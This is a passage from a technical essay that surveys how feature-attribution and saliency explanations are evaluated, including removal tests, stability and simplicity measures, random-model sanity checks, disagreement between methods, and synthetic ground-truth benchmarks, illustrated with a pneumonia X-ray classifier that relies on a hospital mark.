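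Heatmaps from three basic gradient methods were no better than random choice at picking which pixels to erase. Only two methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, clearly beat random choice, and both combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Testing 18 heatmap methods at five levels of pixel removal on three datasets, with five networks for each combination, means training 1,350 networks. ROAR also scores a heatmap method as a whole, so an engineer can't use it to check whether one particular heatmap is right.

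A more basic problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the retrained network isn't the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose an engineer uses ROAR on the pneumonia classifier, and the heatmaps correctly highlight the mark. With the mark erased, the retrained network may learn to recognise the hospital from the rest of the image. Accuracy would then barely change, and the correct heatmaps would get a bad score.

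Conversely, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) shows that ROAR can reward a heatmap for finding information in the data that the model doesn't use. The paper describes data with two features, where the label always equals the first feature and the second is noise. Suppose half the heatmaps highlight the first feature and half the second, depending on the model. If a tester replaces these with heatmaps that always highlight the first feature, the new heatmaps contain no information about any model. But the ROAR score improves, because erasing the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the label.

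Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring can't add information about the model, since the blurring formula doesn't use the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. With a blurred heatmap, the tester erases solid patches instead of scattered pixels, and patches are harder for a network to fill in. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels missing were 71% accurate, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle.

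### Better filling-in

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that retraining can also go wrong because the shape of the erased area can reveal the answer. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good heatmap highlights the object, and the tester erases it. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the erased area. Its accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

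Rong and colleagues' fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in each erased pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise, so that a network can't easily detect which pixels the tester erased. With this filling, they found that retraining made little difference, so they dropped it and used up to 99% less computation. Rankings of heatmap methods also became more consistent. Previously, a method could do well when the tester erased the most important pixels first and badly when the tester started with the least important.

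ROAD brought the computation needed for removal tests back down, but it didn't solve the problem with blur. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, one kind of blur improved the scores in 78 of the 81 comparisons and the other in 76. They recommend reporting each method's score together with how blurred its heatmaps are.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) is a later compromise between retraining the model and leaving it unchanged. It briefly fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data, and does this once instead of once per explanation method. To check the metric, the researchers degraded an explanation method's output by increasing amounts, which produced versions with a known correct order. F-Fidelity recovered that order more reliably than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. The fine-tuning still changes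 the model, though less than ROAR does, and ranking increasingly noisy explanations is easier than choosing between two plausible ones.

### Metrics that rank the same explanations differently

If these metrics all measured faithfulness, they should at least roughly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires and exams. They compared four heatmap methods and a simple edge detector on one image classifier. For each image, they ranked the methods by their scores on a metric, then measured how far the rankings agreed across images.

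The metrics were often unreliable. The ranking of the heatmap methods varied from image to image, so average scores were a poor guide to which heatmap was best for a particular image. Replacing pixels with the average colour instead of random colours could change the results. Different metrics' scores for the same heatmaps also correlated poorly, and Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics weren't measuring the same thing. The study used only one small network, but *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that results for tabular data also often change when the tester adjusts the test's settings.

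Some of the disagreement between deletion and insertion scores is predictable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, which concentrate on the few pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's score fastest. Insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, because restoring some of the surroundings helps the classifier recognise the object. In the paper's experiments, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion.

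Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that better measurement can't remove the disagreement among these criteria. They built a four-feature model that gives an input a score of 20, and wrote three explanations of that score. They calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency using each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

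| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores better on one metric, and neither noise nor unfamiliar filler causes the disagreement. The attributions in the top row have zero infidelity because they exactly match how much the score falls when each feature is removed alone. But keeping only the two features they rank highest gives a score of just 1, because the effect of those features depends on the others.

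Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics test different claims, and that "this feature mattered" could mean any of them. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's score depends on the selected features, sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it, and infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how much the score changes when the input is altered. On this view, testers should choose the metric that matches the claim the explanation will be used to support. An engineer deciding whether to crop out the corner mark needs to know what happens without it, and comprehensiveness is the closest measure of that. Sufficiency is closer to what a tester needs if the worry is that the mark could make a healthy patient look sick.

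The purpose can also determine what to use as filler. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that replaces the applicant's details with those of an approved applicant. This makes sense because a rejected applicant wants to know how they differed from someone who got the loan. Heatmaps rarely have such an obvious comparison, and an image with a grey rectangle over part of it is unrealistic even if the metric suits the purpose.

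### Judging an explanation by the predictor it induces

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) propose a way to score explanations without removing any of the input. They argue that an explanation of how a model uses its features should contain enough information to rebuild the model's predictions, so they turn each explanation into a simple predictor and test it on data that the explanation method hasn't seen.

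The predictor adds each feature's effect to the average score. In the classifier example, suppose the mark and the shadow each appear in half of the X-rays, independently of each other. The average score is then 0.425. The average is 0.7 for X-rays with the mark and 0.15 for those without it, so the mark's effect is +0.275 when present and −0.275 when absent. The shadow's effect is +0.075 when present and −0.075 when absent. For an X-ray with both, the predictor gives 0.425 + 0.275 + 0.075 = 0.775, and the model's actual score is 0.8.

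The metric is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The explanation here scores 0.99. It falls short of 1 because the mark and shadow add an extra 0.1 when they appear together, which a list of separate effects can't express. An explanation that swapped the two effects would score 0.02.

Averages like these are called partial dependence. SHAP and LIME instead give attributions for one input at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer first average each feature's attributions over inputs with similar values of that feature. They fit only the overall level, because a predictor that could learn more from the data might predict well despite a bad explanation.

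They tested four explanation methods on 13 real tabular datasets. SHAP had the highest average R² at 0.80, followed by ALE (a relative of partial dependence) at 0.71, partial dependence at 0.70 and LIME at 0.54. Fitting a scale for each feature raised LIME's score to 0.76, so its attributions were informative but wrongly scaled. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP was very slightly worse than partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence is the best possible sum of separate effects in that case. SHAP's lead therefore depends on the data.

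They also used damaged explanations to test other metrics. In one test, they shuffled each feature's effects among its values, so that a high dose might appear to have the effect of a low one. Faithfulness correlation scored the intact explanation above the shuffled one 99.8% of the time, and the new metric did so 99.5% of the time. Infidelity did so only 34.7% of the time, so it usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because infidelity mostly tests the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves.

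Across all the damaged explanations, the new metric was no better than faithfulness correlation. Its main advantage is that it comes with an estimate of the highest R² that any sum of separate effects could reach. For the model that outputs 1 if it finds A or B, this is 0.67 when A and B are independent and each is present half the time. A tester who sees a score of 0.67 can then tell that the explanation is as good as its format allows, whereas a comprehensiveness of 0 would suggest that it was worthless. But the estimate is a true limit only when features are independent. On the real data, 48% of the results for methods other than partial dependence exceeded it.

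The new test has a serious weakness when used to find spurious correlations. If the mark and the shadow always appear together in the hospital's data, an explanation that attributes the model's scores entirely to the shadow would predict them perfectly, even if the model relies entirely on the mark. To find out which one the model uses, someone has to show it an X-ray with one and not the other. Removal tests do this, but they make the inputs unnatural, a problem the induced predictor avoids. The new test also hasn't been tried on images, where a single pixel has no consistent meaning from one image to the next.

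### What a good score tells someone debugging a model

A good deletion score for one X-ray means that the model's output falls quickly when the tester overwrites the highlighted pixels with a particular filler. That gives the engineer a good reason to investigate the highlighted region, but it doesn't mean the model has a fault, since an accurate heatmap of a sound model would score just as well. The engineer also can't tell from the score which feature of the region matters, such as the mark's shape, brightness or position.

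Average scores, which papers use to compare methods, are even less informative about rare faults. Suppose the mark appears in one X-ray in fifty, and a heatmap method works perfectly on all the others but produces Map B whenever the mark is there. In the worked example, Map B's deletion score was worse by 0.38, so the method's average would be worse by less than 0.008, about half the gap between RISE and LIME on ImageNet. A team that chose the method with the best average could easily choose one that misses the model's only fault.

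Removing parts of the input is probably more useful to an engineer than the faithfulness score. Once a heatmap highlights the corner, the engineer can carefully erase the mark from a few hundred X-rays, paste it into a few hundred others, and measure how the model's scores change. This keeps the images realistic and gives an estimate of how much the mark adds to a patient's score.

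## Stability, simplicity and the random-model test

Some automated measures work without erasing parts of the input. Stability and simplicity are properties of the explanations themselves, and the random-model test randomizes the model's weights instead of altering the image.

### Stability

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Let E(x) be the list of attributions for an input x, and let x′ be any other input within a small distance of x. Two common measures are:

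- largest change = maximum over x′ of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖
- largest ratio = maximum over x′ of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars stand for distance, and lower values are better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the ratio in 2018, and Yeh and colleagues introduced the largest-change measure, along with infidelity, in 2019. Testers can't try every x′, so they usually sample some and keep the worst result.

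In the X-ray example, SHAP gave the mark 0.55 and the shadow 0.15. If brightening the image by two units moves these attributions to 0.50 and 0.20, the total change is 0.10. If brightening it by one unit moves them to 0.51 and 0.19, the total change is 0.08. The two-unit adjustment produces the largest change, but the one-unit adjustment produces the largest ratio of change to brightening, 0.08 compared with 0.05.

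A heatmap that highlights the centre of every image gets a perfect zero on both measures, whatever the model does. A faithful explanation, on the other hand, can score badly. Erasing the mark changes very few pixels, but it lowers the model's score from 0.8 to 0.2 and the mark's attribution from 0.55 to 0. Map B, which highlights the lungs with or without the mark, looks more stable. Testers can leave out changes that shift the model's output, but then they have to decide how large a shift is too large.

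A faithful explanation of an erratic model should be unstable. For example, suppose a classifier's score climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 and falls back again every time the brightness rises by 1%. Its gradient is 1.6 per percentage point on the way up and −1.6 on the way down, so the explanation can reverse between two X-rays that look identical to a doctor. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, would give a stable answer close to zero and hide a problem that an engineer needs to see. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) calls this the "stability-fidelity trade-off" in its subtitle.

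Instability can also come from the explanation method. Gradients in deep networks often look like noise and have little to do with the prediction, so smoothing them may do more good than harm. Researchers have made images that turn the heatmap into an arbitrary pattern without changing the model's output. An engineer can't tell from a stability score whether the instability comes from the model or the explanation method, but can check whether the model's output changes along with the explanation. If it does, the model is probably erratic.

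Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, use stability to decide when a model should leave a case to a person instead of answering. In their main experiments, an explanation counts as low quality if it is among the 10% least stable, among the 10% least faithful, or implausible to a simulated expert. Using instability as a warning in this way is sensible, but a 10% cut-off flags a tenth of the explanations even when all of them are fine.

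### Simplicity

The crudest measure of simplicity is the number of features with attributions above some threshold. Another is entropy, which is low when a few features hold most of the total attribution. If aᵢ is the attribution of feature i:

- share of feature i: pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)
- entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

For the X-ray, the shares are 0.79 and 0.21 and the entropy is 0.75 bits. Equal attributions would give 1 bit. An explanation that gives all the attribution to a single feature has an entropy of 0, the best possible score, even if it is the wrong feature.

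The score also depends on what the explanation counts as one feature. If the mark covers 400 pixels, a heatmap that spreads its weight equally over them has an entropy of 8.6 bits. An explanation that treats the whole mark as one feature has an entropy of 0, even though it identifies the same evidence. We therefore can't use the two scores to judge which explanation is better.

People find short explanations easier to use, but some faults are complex. The network that Zech and colleagues trained could recognise a hospital from many parts of an image. A heatmap with one bright corner would score well for simplicity but leave out most of those parts.

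### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model. The tester replaces the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, with random numbers, which should change the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help an engineer debug the network.

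"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" started at the output end of the network and worked back, randomising more of the weights at each step and comparing the new heatmap with the original. This took 17 steps for an ImageNet classifier. The paper also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which throws away negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps even when all the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any model.

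With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from black, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the correlation between the new and original signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised, it can't depend on the relationship between the scan and the diagnosis.

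### Criticisms of the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop integrated gradients, responded to a preliminary version of the study in *A Note about*. They blamed the method's apparent failure on the way the study compared heatmaps. The comparison ignored signs and included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. Integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero by definition, and these shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero.

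Adebayo and colleagues then reported results with and without the signs of the heatmap values. They still warned that an analyst could visually mistake a heatmap from a scrambled model for a legitimate one. Both sides seem to be right, because the numbers depend on the model, but someone who looks only at the outline of the bird won't notice that.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result of the random-model test depends on the task. A digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar heatmaps could then be correct. They made a harder task by putting two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed the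 test. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps, but the task resembles the pneumonia case, where the mark and the lungs are in different places.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more serious problems. Testers usually score the test by measuring how similar the heatmaps look before and after randomisation, with low similarity counting as good. Heatmaps of pure noise barely resemble each other, so they get excellent scores, which gives noisy gradient methods an advantage. In Binder and colleagues' tests, Guided Backpropagation beat several of those methods at finding the regions that changed the model's output when blurred.

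The other problem is that a partly randomised network still shares layers with the original. If its early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, random or not, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs still correlated strongly with the original outputs, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

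They accept the basic idea that scrambling the model should affect the explanation, but they advise using the test as a pass-or-fail check and not to rank the methods that pass. Even a pass may not mean much. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made two existing methods pass with a small modification, comparing the gradients for all the labels instead of using only the chosen label's, and its conclusion calls for subtler tests.

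Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it doesn't need to compare two heatmaps. That should remove the advantage of pure noise, which is about as complex before randomisation as after. Hedström et al. report that both versions are more reliable than the original, but they still only test whether a heatmap depends on the weights, not whether it highlights the right thing.

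### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many spots that some appeared to respond by chance, and it did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that research on explanations has a similar problem. Besides work on heatmaps, it cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features in random networks, and circuit searches found many incompatible explanations of those networks.

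The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's internal activity. Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that the model has learned the property. To test this, the paper trains the same kind of probe on many copies of the model with random weights and calculates:

- p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (1 + number of random copies)

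If three of 100 random copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low p means a random network would rarely produce a result this good.

One experiment tested whether the activity of BERT, a language model from 2018, showed if a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. A randomized network still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a probe can probably learn to spot words like "awful" without the model's training. This result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the randomized copies grew in the later layers.

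Other findings partly held up in this test. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In Pythia, a small language model, probes could estimate the coordinates of places from their names with an R² of about 0.45 before the text reached the model's main layers. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than versions with those layers randomised. The comparison separates what the model computes from what was already in the input.

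In addition to the test with random copies, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would then report its uncertainty, as medical researchers do for a drug's effect in a trial.

Sometimes more data won't reduce the uncertainty, because several explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is another model that outputs 1 if either A or B is 1, but here A and B are internal components that copy the same input. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since they are equally simple. A tester can settle it by interfering with the model. If the tester forces A to 1 when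 the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Until someone does that, either explanation could be right.

The paper argues that engineers still need statistics when they judge explanations by whether they help with a real task. Without a comparison and an estimate of uncertainty, a test of usefulness can also produce a false positive like the dead salmon's. The paper exempts exploratory work, which seems right. An engineer who follows a heatmap to a mark in the corner of an X-ray can erase the mark and check whether the model's output changes, so a false lead wastes only an afternoon. A tester who cites the heatmap as evidence that a model is safe needs much stronger support for that claim.

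The test takes little computation. Twenty random copies are enough to reach a p below 0.05, and some alternatives to full randomisation need only one run of the model. But a trained classifier can easily beat a random network. For the pneumonia model, I expect a comparison with networks trained on data in which both hospitals had equal rates of disease to be more informative. If a heatmap looked the same for those networks, it couldn't be showing the fault.

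### When explanation methods disagree

An engineer who runs both LIME and SHAP on the same X-ray may get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, and mostly didn't care about the exact numbers, which different methods calculate on different scales.

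Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision. One gives income +0.5, debt −0.3 and age +0.1, and the other gives income +0.4, debt −0.6 and age −0.2. The top-feature measures below use the two largest attributions from each method, ignoring sign when ranking them.

| Measure | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
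| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation of the two rankings of all three features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

One study compared six explanation methods on tabular data, news text and photographs. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on text than on tabular data. On text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, working with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

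Some of the better scores are less impressive than they look. One dataset, on defendants' risk of reoffending, had only seven features, and the measures compared the top five. Any two sets of five from seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and picking features at random would give an average of 0.71.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. If a model's score is 2a + b, and an input has a = 0.1 and b = 3, the gradient ranks a first, because a small change in a has twice the effect of the same change in b. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.2 for a and 3 for b, so b comes first. An engineer needs the gradient to know how a small change in a would affect the score, and the product to know which input contributed most to it.

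Practitioners don't seem to choose this way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7%. Their most common reasons were that a method had a better theory or was newer (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data (23%).

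The study's best-known result is that 86% of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work resolved them with arbitrary rules or didn't know how to. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that a better-established practice exists.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make a model easier to work with, but two methods can agree and still be wrong, for example if both overlook the mark in the corner.

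### Where stability helps and where it gets in the way

Experts rated stability second only to faithfulness for improving a model, but its value depends on the job. It matters most when an engineer compares explanations. If LIME gives different attributions each time it runs on the same model, a difference between the explanations for last month's model and this month's could be noise. Random variation in the explanations would also set off false alarms when a team monitors a model after release. A safety committee also needs to know that a second run would produce the same evidence.

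For these jobs, the useful check is whether the method gives the same explanation when rerun on the same model and input. Stability across different inputs is a more doubtful goal. An engineer looking for erratic behaviour needs explanations that change whenever the basis for the model's output changes, even between two nearly identical X-rays. Someone searching for a rare spurious correlation needs the heatmap to move to the corner as soon as the mark appears. After a repair changes the model, the explanation should change too. A team that chooses the method with the best stability score could therefore get the one least able to show these changes.

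## Agreement with a known answer and with human expectation

A heatmap that passes the random-model test may still highlight the wrong thing. To check, testers need a right answer to compare it with. Some researchers build a dataset or model so that they know what the model relies on, and comparing an explanation with that known mechanism measures its faithfulness. Others ask people what the model should rely on, or reuse existing human annotations, such as object outlines. Comparing an explanation with these human answers measures its plausibility.

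Agreement with a known answer and agreement with human expectation are easy to confuse because they are calculated the same way. Dembinsky and colleagues put both in one group of metrics, which covers 69 papers that use human annotations and 50 that use synthetic data, though they specify which property each kind measures. The term "ground truth" adds to the confusion. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of eight image datasets, uses it for annotations that include people's own markings.

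The two comparisons give opposite results for the faulty pneumonia classifier. Doctors would agree with Map B, which highlights the lungs, but a tester needs Map A, which highlights the hospital's mark.

### Outlines and marked words

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, the best-known way to compare heatmaps with human annotations. The tester finds the brightest point of each heatmap and counts a hit if it falls inside the annotated object. The score is the fraction of heatmaps that produce a hit.

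Zhang and colleagues wanted heatmaps that could locate objects in photographs. An object's outline is the right answer for that task, but it may be the wrong one for an explanation. In one of their photographs, the heatmap for "father" mostly highlights the child, which they took as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with children. If an annotator had outlined the man, the pointing game would count this informative heatmap as a miss.

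The score also depends on the size of the target. If an object fills half of a photograph, a randomly chosen pixel will hit it 50% of the time. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* uses the pointing game on images of the retina, where a randomly chosen pixel would hit the smallest type of damage 0.09% of the time.

Other metrics use the whole highlighted area. Intersection over union divides the area that the heatmap and the outline share by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 400 pixels, Map B highlights 500 and the two areas share 300, the score is 300/600, or 0.5.

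For text, people mark the words that support a label, called a rationale. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for a positive film review. Suppose an explanation selects "great", "movie" and "the". Two of its three words are in the rationale, so its precision is 0.67. It includes both marked words, so its recall is 1. The usual score, F1, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.8.

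*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of networks that process graphs, objects to earlier papers that called agreement with human rationales "accuracy", because a model may not reason as people do. Human rationales, the words people mark as reasons for their labels, may not even be a good standard for explaining those labels. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied faithfulness metrics to human rationales from six datasets and reports that both the rationales and the metrics can fail.

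### What disagreement with people can mean

Heatmaps for real chest X-ray models often miss the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions, as Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind a human benchmark when the diseased area was small or had a complex shape. Its heatmaps matched the annotated area more closely when the model was more confident.

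Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, so they might have missed small areas that the model used. Or the model might have used something else. Comparing the heatmap with a doctor's outline can't show which is true. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know this, even though a hospital that wants software to point out disease does not.

The comparison is more useful alongside a removal test. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests using both to find classifiers that have learned an effective but counterintuitive rule. Map A would do well in a removal test, where the tester erases the pixels it highlights, but badly in the pointing game. That combination would give an engineer a good reason to look at the corner.

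Using agreement with people to choose an explanation method is much riskier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People often explain their actions to justify themselves or persuade others. A system trained to sound convincing would be rewarded for the same thing, although its user wants to know how it works.

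### Data in which only one feature can predict the label

A model may ignore a mark planted on the X-rays of sick patients, because the lungs still predict the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and treated the background as the only correct answer. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

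Their solution is to make the original image useless for predicting the label. For the X-rays, it would work like this:

1. Toss a coin for each X-ray and label it "pneumonia" or "healthy" accordingly, whatever the patient had.
2. Add the mark to every X-ray now labelled "pneumonia".
3. Train a model on these images and test it on new ones prepared in the same way.
4. Use the model to test explanations only if its accuracy is far above 50%.

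A model that ignored the mark would be right about half the time. On 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy would be less than one in 10⁴³, so a model that does reach 95% must be using the mark.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of similar bird species. They trained 100 networks, each with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, the researchers calculated how much of each heatmap's total attribution fell inside the altered area:

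- share = sum of |aᵢ| inside the area / sum of |aᵢ| over the whole image

The share should be close to 100%, since nothing outside the area could help. SHAP did best of the five methods but averaged only 69%. The altered area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have scored about 40%.

A network can also recognise the unaltered class by the absence of the artefact. In the X-ray version, a heatmap that highlighted the empty corner of a "healthy" image would therefore be correct, and Zhou and colleagues score it that way. The heatmaps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a tester who wanted to know why a model had cleared a patient. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, but engineers need the most help with faint ones.

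In practice, the lungs and the artefact both carry information. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. If r is 0.7, a model that ignores the artefact can be at most 70% accurate, while a model that uses it is 100% accurate. Adding the artefact before the lungs raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it after them raises accuracy from 70% to 100%. The average gain is 40 points out of a total of 50, so under Shapley values the artefact should get at least 80% of the attribution. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. As r rose, its attribution to watermarks fell, as it should, but its attribution to the other artefacts didn't follow this pattern.

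The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to tell the two groups apart with over 97% accuracy. Researchers sometimes use such a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. A human rationale would be useless as a standard here, because a person might mark "best I have ever had", and an explanation that correctly selected "the" would score zero.

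### Synthetic images and tables

Researchers can also generate the whole input. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. Because the background doesn't predict the shape, a heatmap that highlights the background is wrong. The test also assumes that the model uses the whole shape, but a model might recognise a triangle from a single corner.

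Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this assumption by measuring what the model uses. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The importance of a part is the fall in the model's score when they remove it:

- importance of part j = score of the whole bird − score of the bird without part j

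The original FunnyBirds training data includes birds with missing parts, so removing a wing doesn't produce an image unfamiliar to the model. Each part's importance comes from the model's behaviour, so the known answer is available even when the model is inaccurate or relies on the wrong part.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into silhouettes, and the silhouettes' outlines into time series. They also made a table with three features, where the "removal" lowers a feature by one step on a scale of 100. To compare an explanation with the measured importance, they took the smaller of the two shares for each component and added them up. If the mark deserves 80% of the attribution and an explanation gives it 30%, the similarity is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A perfect match scores 1. They tested nine methods, including these five:

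| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

No method did well on all the data. SHAP's very poor performance on time series may be partly due to its settings, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the best score, 0.932, on a metric that tests whether important areas rank above random ones. It separated the bird from the background but didn't identify which parts of the bird mattered.

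The gradient's near-perfect score on the table is weaker evidence of its quality than it appears, because the test measures how much the output changes when a feature falls by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. SHAP scores lower because it measures a different quantity. Like other removal tests, this one also fails to detect the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

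### Networks with a known circuit

Even perfectly controlled data may allow several solutions, and a trained model could learn any of them. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that synthetic data gives a trustworthy answer only when researchers pair it with a model they built by hand. For language models, the tool Tracr can convert a short program into a working transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. But most of the numbers inside such a network are zero, which makes it very different from a trained one.

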